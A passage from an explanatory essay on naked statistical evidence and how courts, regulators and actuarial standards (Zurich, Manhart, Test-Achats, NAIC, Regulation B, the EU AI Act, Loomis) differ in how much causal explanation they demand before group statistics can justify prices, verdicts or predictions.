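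In *Naked Statistical Evidence of Liability* (1992), Gary Wells studied verdicts as well as probability estimates. Participants read versions of the bus case with different kinds of evidence, each making it equally likely that the defendant's bus was responsible. They gave similar probabilities but were much less willing to hold the company liable when the evidence was only a base rate. People were still reluctant when the base rate was the company's share of accidents instead of its share of traffic. Wells concluded that evidence affects verdicts when assuming something about what happened would change what people believe about the evidence. For example, if people assume the bus wasn't blue, they must also believe that a witness who said it was blue was wrong, but they have no reason to change their belief about the company's share of traffic.

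This is close to sensitivity, so Enoch and colleagues seem to have described how people think. Whether people are right to think this way is less clear. The cab problem is a reason to distrust intuition, because people treat its two versions differently even though the correct answer is the same. Wells's results are harder to dismiss, since his participants understood that the company was probably responsible and were still reluctant to find it liable.

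The participants may have been applying a sensible rule to an artificial case. In a real case, nobody guarantees that the only relevant difference between two bus companies is their size. A plaintiff who offers nothing but market share may have found a witness whose testimony would hurt the case. Someone who has learned to distrust such evidence will probably distrust it even when an experimenter has ruled these worries out. The experiments are therefore evidence that the intuition is common, but not that it would still be correct if the numbers were certain.

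### Blame, prices and precautions

Lara Buchak argues that blame requires belief, and that a bare statistic can justify confidence but not belief. If a phone disappears from a room with ten men and one woman, the owner isn't entitled to blame the nearest man just because of the numbers. Krauss doubts that this argument applies to civil trials, where the aim may be to compensate victims or reduce accidents. The argument is more plausible for criminal convictions, which express blame.

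An insurer can set a price without blaming anyone. If it estimates that a young man has a 9 percent chance of making a claim this year, the estimate can be reasonable whether or not he makes one. The arguments about causal links, sensitivity, normal errors and relevant alternatives concern the claim that a person did something, so they don't count against the price. The arguments about fairness to groups and individuals still apply. Higher prices fall repeatedly on the same people, as Bolinger's wrongful verdicts do, though they harm each person much less. And if a recorder in the car would show how a customer drives at low cost, the insurer has a reason to offer one under Lippert-Rasmussen's duty to use available information.

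People often have to take precautions before they can get better evidence. Liu and Liang imagine a deadly virus and a vaccine that causes severe discomfort to the few people who are naturally immune. A simple test would identify them, but many people would die while the doctors waited for the results. In this case, vaccinating everyone doesn't disrespect the people who are immune. If the vaccine would kill them, the doctors would have a much stronger reason to test first. How much the doctors have to find out about each person depends on the harm caused by waiting to find out and on what happens to people the rule doesn't fit.

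Police searches and job screening fall in between. A search doesn't declare anyone guilty, and lawyers put the suspicion needed for a brief stop at only about 10 to 50 percent. But if 20 percent of the people police search are carrying something illegal, the other 80 percent have been treated as suspects despite having nothing illegal on them. An employer can also reject a young man for a driving job without accusing him of anything, but he still loses the job.

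The same decision-maker may do several of these things. An insurer can use crash rates to set the 25-year-old's premium before any accident happens. If it later refuses to pay for an accident because it believes he was speeding, it is making a claim about what he did and needs evidence from that particular accident.

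## How much explanation do courts, regulators and professions demand?

In 1983 Michael Bates complained that Zurich Insurance charged him more for car insurance than it would have charged a single woman of his age with the same driving record, or a driver over 25. Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibited discrimination by age, sex and marital status, but allowed insurers to distinguish by these traits on "reasonable and bona fide" grounds. Nobody disputed Zurich's good faith, so the courts had to decide whether a statistical link was a reasonable ground.

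A board of inquiry ruled for Bates, but two Ontario courts then ruled for Zurich. In June 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada also ruled for Zurich, five to two, in *Ontario Human Rights Commission v. Zurich Insurance Company*.

The Ontario Human Rights Commission's *Case summaries* say that the majority considered a discriminatory practice reasonable if it followed sound and accepted insurance practice and there was no practical alternative. Young men had more accidents than other drivers, and more serious ones, which met the first condition. But Justice Sopinka, writing for the majority, did not think the correlation was enough by itself, because discrimination based only on averages would perpetuate stereotypes. Zurich won because in 1983 nobody had the figures to support another way of setting prices. The Commission's *Human rights issues in insurance* adds that the court thought three years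 of records would provide meaningful statistics and told insurers to "strive to avoid" using the traits listed in the Code.

Justice L'Heureux-Dubé dissented because she thought an insurer had to show a causal connection between the trait and the risk. Insurers had never separated the effects of age, sex and marital status from those of other factors, and in her view they had relied on myth and stereotype instead. She pointed out that Zurich already set premiums for drivers over 25 by their accident records and the distance they drove, and she saw no evidence that this method would fail for younger drivers.

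Justice McLachlin accepted the majority's test and didn't ask for a causal connection, but thought Zurich had failed the test. The insurer had to prove that there was no practical alternative. It had proved only that it had no data on alternatives, and it could have collected that data. Excusing insurers for missing data would give them a reason not to collect it.

The driving records that insurers now have would matter under all three opinions. In the Spanish and Belgian studies, sex no longer helped to predict how often young people claimed once the insurer knew how far they drove. This is the kind of separation L'Heureux-Dubé found missing, and it counts against using sex. The records also give insurers a practical alternative, so a complainant like Bates might well win under the majority's test, at least if he had agreed to a recorder in his car. A challenge to a first quote would be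 a harder case because the insurer has no driving data yet.

An insurer with no figures at all is in a weaker position than Zurich was. In 1996 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for Betty-Lu Gibbs, whose employer's insurance plan replaced the income of workers who became disabled. The plan paid until age 65 for a physical disability but stopped after two years for a mental disability unless the person was in a mental institution. The judges noted that Zurich had presented evidence that other ways of measuring risk were impractical, whereas this limit seemed to be based on a stereotype about people with mental disabilities.

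An insurer can win a case with good evidence of a mechanism, but the person who needs the cover still goes without it. Gary Thornton, who had HIV, applied for disability benefits eleven months after starting a job. The plan excluded conditions for which an employee had seen a doctor in the 90 days before coverage began. Ontario law allowed such an exclusion only if the condition substantially increased the risk. A court found in 1995 that HIV did, and Thornton lost.

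In *Insurance Industry Practices*, written after these cases, the Ontario Human Rights Commission accepts that insurers don't have to prove a cause. It would still prefer causal evidence, but notes that actuaries rarely establish a causal link between risk and traits such as age or sex.

### What an Ontario regulator meant by causality

In 1997 an insurer asked the Ontario Insurance Commission, then the industry's regulator, to approve a new pricing system based partly on whether customers had a credit card, had gone bankrupt, or had a stable job and home. The commission scheduled a hearing instead of approving it, and the insurer withdrew its application before the hearing began.

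In its response to the application, the regulator called causality one indicator that a pricing system is reasonable. It explained that customers should be able to "logically deduce how they are being rated" and tell how their driving affects the price. This is an odd definition of causality, because an 80-year-old's slow reflexes may well cause accidents even though driving differently can't speed them up. The regulator seems to have wanted prices that customers could understand and influence, as did many people in the surveys about fair pricing. The Ontario Human Rights Commission observes that this test is stricter than the one Zurich had to meet. Because the insurer withdrew, nobody found out whether the regulator could have enforced it.

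### Beer and pensions in the United States

Oklahoma used to let women buy beer with 3.2 percent alcohol at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state defended this as a road safety measure, citing figures that police had arrested 2 percent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18 percent of women of that age.

In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. A state that treats men and women differently has to show that the difference substantially advances an important goal, and Justice Brennan called the fit between being male and driving drunk "unduly tenuous". He also suspected that the police were more likely to arrest a drunk young man and see a drunk young woman safely home. The law also only stopped young men from buying the beer, so they could still drink what a woman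 had bought.

Justice Rehnquist dissented, partly because he thought the figures showed a large enough difference between the sexes. He had a point, since the arrest rate for men was 11 times the rate for women. At those rates, the police would arrest 200 of 10,000 men and 18 of 10,000 women. A ban on selling beer to the men would cover 92 percent of the people arrested, but it would also cover 9,800 men whom the police would not have arrested.

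An insurer could make much better use of the same arrest figures, because it can set a price in proportion to the risk, while a ban on beer can't be scaled down to match a 2 percent risk. If every arrest meant $10,000 in claims, the insurer could charge men $200 and women $18, and a man who never drank would overpay by $200 at most.

Two years later the court rejected a much more reliable group statistic. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made its female employees pay 14.84 percent more into the pension fund than men, because women live longer on average and so collect more. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the judges accepted that the average was right. But the Civil Rights Act prohibits employers from discriminating against any individual because of sex, and many women don't live as long as the average man. Justice Stevens concluded that even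 a true generalization about women was not enough reason to charge a woman more if it didn't apply to her.

Stevens noted that much of the difference in lifespan might be due to men smoking more, and that actuaries could also find differences between races. But the decision didn't depend on the explanation. Even if researchers had worked out exactly why women live longer, a woman who was going to die at 66 would still have paid extra for years she wouldn't live.

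Neither case stops an ordinary insurer from taking a customer's sex into account, because *Craig* applies to governments and *Manhart* to employers. Most US states still let insurers charge men and women different prices for at least some kinds of insurance.

### The European Union's rule on sex

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to treat men and women equally but let member states make an exception if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium made one for life insurance, and the consumer association Test-Achats challenged it.

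In a 2010 advisory opinion to the EU's highest court, Advocate General Juliane Kokott argued that insurers should not treat people differently because of risks that are merely statistically linked to their sex. She noted that how long people live also depends on their work, diet, smoking, drinking and exercise, and that men's and women's habits had become more alike. In her view, insurers used sex mainly because it was easy to record. She would have allowed them to use it only if it was certain that a relevant difference between men and women made this necessary.

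An insurer could weaken its own case by trying to pass Kokott's test. If it proved that young men claim more because they drive farther, it would have explained the correlation, but it could then charge by distance and would have no further reason to use sex.

The court ruled in March 2011 on a narrower ground and did not adopt Kokott's distinction. It held that an exception with no time limit worked against the directive's purpose of equal treatment. The judges gave insurers until December 2012 to adjust. Since then, insurers in the EU have not been allowed to charge a man more than an otherwise identical woman, even if they have better statistics or a better explanation.

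### What actuaries have to show

The professional standard for American actuaries requires much less explanation. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), usually called ASOP 12, directs actuaries to choose characteristics that are related to expected outcomes such as cost. They can show this with a correlation and don't have to establish cause and effect.

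ASOP 12 never requires actuaries to explain the mechanism behind a correlation. If the mechanism is obvious, they can sometimes do without statistics too, so they may not need data to show that people with very poor, uncorrected eyesight are riskier drivers. They should also choose characteristics that they can verify and that customers can't easily manipulate. "Blindness" is too vague, for example, but "vision corrected to no better than 20/100" is acceptable.

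ASOP 12 counts price differences as equitable if they reflect material differences in expected cost. An accurate price for women of childbearing age or for people with a family history of cancer is therefore equitable under this standard, whatever the reason for the higher cost. Actuaries still have to obey laws that forbid such prices.

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2024), a draft that was open for comment until May 2024, proposes a somewhat stricter standard. Under it, an actuary should have a "rational explanation" that the link between a characteristic and the risk is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but still doesn't have to demonstrate a cause. An actuary who lacks clear evidence of a consistent link may use professional judgment instead, so the draft doesn't strictly require a correlation either. Actuaries should also consider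 whether their classifications could have unintended effects on some people, but the draft doesn't specify what to do if they find any.

A task force was still working on the revision during 2025, according to the Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). In mid-2026, the board's *Ongoing Exposure Drafts* still included the 2024 version. Until the board adopts a replacement, actuaries work under the 2005 standard.

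### What is a rational explanation?

In the United States, each state regulates its own insurers, and most states prohibit prices that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. The state regulators' own organization, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), published *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) to advise state officials on how to check the models that insurers use to set prices.

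The NAIC defines a rational explanation as a "plausible narrative" that connects an input to real circumstances or behavior that contribute to the risk. A consumer or other educated layperson should be able to understand it easily. It doesn't need strict proof of causality, but it should give the regulator enough confidence that the input is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners gives two reasons for wanting an explanation for a correlation. A regulator can use the explanation to defend an approved price to a consumer, a legislator or the media. The explanation can also make the regulator more confident that the correlation is not "spurious, temporary, or limited to the specific datasets" that the insurer analyzed.

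A story that ordinary people can follow is useful for the first purpose but much less useful for the second, because people can also invent plausible stories for false correlations, as in the earlier example of the lender who asked a colleague to explain each link. Credit scores would easily pass, since they have at least five plausible explanations and the regulator requires only one. The letter in a Dutch house number would probably pass too, because it may indicate a flat. The requirement would still exclude some factors, such as star signs.

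The NAIC also recommends that insurers submit evidence that the whole pricing plan works, and that regulators find out how often the insurer updates its model. These checks protect better than an explanation does against a correlation that is about to stop holding.

Explaining a price is also different from explaining a risk. The NAIC provides a sample form for insurers to show regulators which policy's premium would rise by the largest percentage under their new prices, and why. The example is an imaginary Las Vegas policy covering a man of 54, a woman of 49 and a man of 25. Its premium was $550, and the new prices would add $165 before the insurer applied a limit on increases.

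| Reason for the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| New price factor for a 25-year-old man | $66.00 |
| $1,000 collision deductible | $61.60 |
| Area | $27.10 |
| Model of one of the cars | $10.29 |

A regulator could use this form to check the insurer's arithmetic, but not to learn why a 25-year-old man costs more to insure.

### The industry's objection

In March 2020, NAMIC, a trade association of mutual insurance companies, objected to an earlier draft of the NAIC's advice, which told regulators to ask for insurers' "basic, causal understanding" of how each input relates to risk. NAMIC replied that correlation was the legal standard. It said that courts judged an input by how accurately it predicted losses and had refused to require a causal connection. In NAMIC's view, legislators could ban an input they disliked, but regulators had no authority to add a requirement through a white paper.

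NAMIC has an interest in fewer restrictions, but its legal argument was reasonable. The NAIC acknowledges in the final version that its advice can't change the law, and its definition there expressly doesn't require proof of causality. NAMIC also argued that correlated inputs make premiums more accurate, which is true only while the correlations last. The NAIC was worried about correlations that might not last.

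The definition's influence depends on the states, many of which have no actuary on staff at their insurance department. States can ask the NAIC's reviewers for help. NAIC (2025), a draft manual for those reviewers, includes the 2020 white paper as an appendix, so the definition remains part of their guidance. But the reviewers don't recommend accepting or rejecting an input, and they don't check whether it affects some racial or other protected groups more than others. Their reports are confidential, so customers can't look there for the explanation of an input.

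New York went further in July 2024, when its Department of Financial Services sent insurers a circular letter about artificial intelligence and outside data on consumers. Under the letter, insurers should be able to show that the link between an input and the risk is clear, empirical, statistically significant and rational. They should also test whether their models disproportionately disadvantage protected groups. If a model does, the insurer should look for a less discriminatory alternative that would meet its business needs. The letter combines the NAIC's request for an explanation with something like the Canadian court's question about alternatives.

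### Lending

In the US, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, defines an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" credit scoring system. The lender has to build it from data on borrowers who did and did not prove creditworthy, validate it with accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically. The definition doesn't require the lender to know why an input predicts repayment.

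A lender whose scoring system meets the definition can also use an applicant's age as a predictor, as long as it doesn't count against anyone aged 62 or over. A lender that relies on a loan officer's judgment generally can't use age that way. But a lender can't use race or sex, however well its system has been validated.

Lenders have to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision, but they don't have to explain how those reasons relate to repaying a loan. The official commentary on the regulation uses the age of the applicant's car as an example. If it was a main reason for the rejection, the lender has to say so, even if the applicant can't see the connection. An input that is too obscure for the NAIC's educated layperson could therefore be acceptable in a credit score.

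Regulation B is stricter than the NAIC in that a lender has to keep checking that a correlation still holds, but laxer in that the lender doesn't have to explain it. Repeated checks protect against a correlation produced by luck or last year's economy. But a validation sample drawn from the lender's own borrowers can have the same flaw every year, as the staff records did for the firm that hired on test scores or referrals. A lender that had to explain the correlation might notice the flaw.

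### Predicting crime

Since February 2025, the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has prohibited using AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality. The act's preamble gives nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that are not enough on their own. The police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

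A prohibited system would remain illegal even with a validation study and a causal explanation. If researchers proved that debt leads some people to steal, and explained every step, the police still couldn't use a program that picked out potential thieves from their debts alone. They would need evidence that a particular person was involved in a particular theft. Many philosophers think a court needs something similar for a verdict.

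American courts are more willing to use such predictions. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, courts and parole boards across the country use tools such as COMPAS to estimate the risk that someone will reoffend. COMPAS is correct about 65 percent of the time, roughly as often as people with no expertise in criminal justice.

Eric Loomis challenged the use of a COMPAS risk score in his sentencing, partly because the company that made the tool kept its workings secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider such scores, but could not let them determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The court also required a written warning to judges that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. The warning is accurate, but a judge sentencing an individual may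 find it hard to apply.

### When a neutral input affects groups differently

The rules on sex in insurance cover direct use of a protected trait, while disparate-impact rules cover the use of other inputs that put a protected group at a disadvantage. The US Supreme Court introduced the idea of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or certain test scores for its better jobs, which excluded far more Black than white workers, and it hadn't shown that either requirement was related to performance in those jobs.

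In disparate-impact employment cases, the worker first has to show that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The worker can still win by identifying a less harmful alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

Federal guidelines from 1978 let employers defend a test without knowing how it works, by showing a statistically significant correlation between its scores and some important measure of job performance. The disadvantaged group can therefore demand evidence of a correlation, but not a causal explanation. That right can still be valuable, since an employer who had relied on an untested impression would have no such evidence.

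The federal government has since turned against these rules. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing them as far as the law allows. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organizations that receive federal money.

But a president can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote the employment test into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and the Supreme Court decided in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act also allows disparate-impact claims. Workers and tenants can still bring such claims themselves, and many states have their own laws. So in late 2026, whether an employer has to justify a test that excludes one group more than another depends largely on whether someone sues.

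### Which rules demand the most understanding?

The table lists these rules roughly from least to most demanding, using the degrees of understanding introduced at the start: a correlation, a replicated correlation, a plausible explanation and a causal account.

| Rule | What the decision-maker needs | Degree of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| ASOP 12 (2005) | A correlation, or sometimes an obvious link | Correlation |
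| *Zurich*, majority | A correlation, accepted practice and no practical alternative | Correlation |
| Regulation B | A scoring system validated repeatedly | Replicated correlation |
| ASOP 12 draft (2024) | A rational explanation | Plausible explanation |
| NAIC white paper | A rational explanation and evidence that the plan works | Plausible explanation |
| New York circular | A rational, significant link and a search for alternatives if protected groups do worse | Plausible explanation |
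| *Zurich*, L'Heureux-Dubé | A causal connection | Causal account |
| Kokott's opinion | A certain and relevant difference between the sexes | Causal account |
| *Manhart*, *Test-Achats*, EU AI Act | No explanation of the group difference is enough | Not applicable |

Both rules that require a causal account come from opinions that did not become law. Courts and regulators have mostly either accepted less than a causal account or prohibited using group membership. *Craig* doesn't fit in the table because the judges objected mainly to how weakly sex predicted drunk driving, and a better explanation would not have improved the prediction.

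The rules do not consistently become stricter when more is at stake. They seem to in the EU's ban on predicting crime, since an innocent person could end up under investigation. But *Craig* produced a much stricter rule than the one for lenders, even though the young men in that case only had to wait three years to buy weak beer, while a lender can stop someone from buying a house. In Wisconsin, a judge deciding on a prison sentence can consider a score whose workings nobody outside the company may see, while a car insurer whose regulator follows the NAIC's advice would have to explain its inputs more fully.

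The protected status of the group is a better guide. Most of these rules protect sex more than age, and age more than the age of someone's car. EU insurers can still charge the young more, and American lenders can use age in a validated score. But more protection doesn't usually mean that decision-makers have to explain the correlation better. For race, and in many settings for sex, no explanation would justify using it. An employer who could fully explain why Black Americans die younger than white Americans still couldn't set employees' pension contributions by race.

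This makes sense if the objection is to burdening people for belonging to a group, as in *Manhart*. It makes less sense if the objection is that the correlation might be spurious, because a correlation with race is no more likely to be spurious than one with a house number. Age, sex and race have been recorded for decades, and researchers know far more about them than about most of the inputs a lender might find by searching its data. The law therefore often forbids the use of the best-understood group differences while allowing the use of some that are barely understood.

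The availability of alternatives matters too, though only some of the rules mention it. It was decisive for the majority in *Zurich*, it gives workers a last chance to win a disparate-impact case, and New York's insurers have to consider it when protected groups do worse. Under such rules, using a correlation can become unlawful within a few years, even if it remains just as accurate, because someone has found a cheap way to measure what the group label stood for. Zurich won in 1992 because it had no figures for 1983 on how far young men drove. An insurer that offers its customers a driving app would find it harder to argue that it lacked such data.
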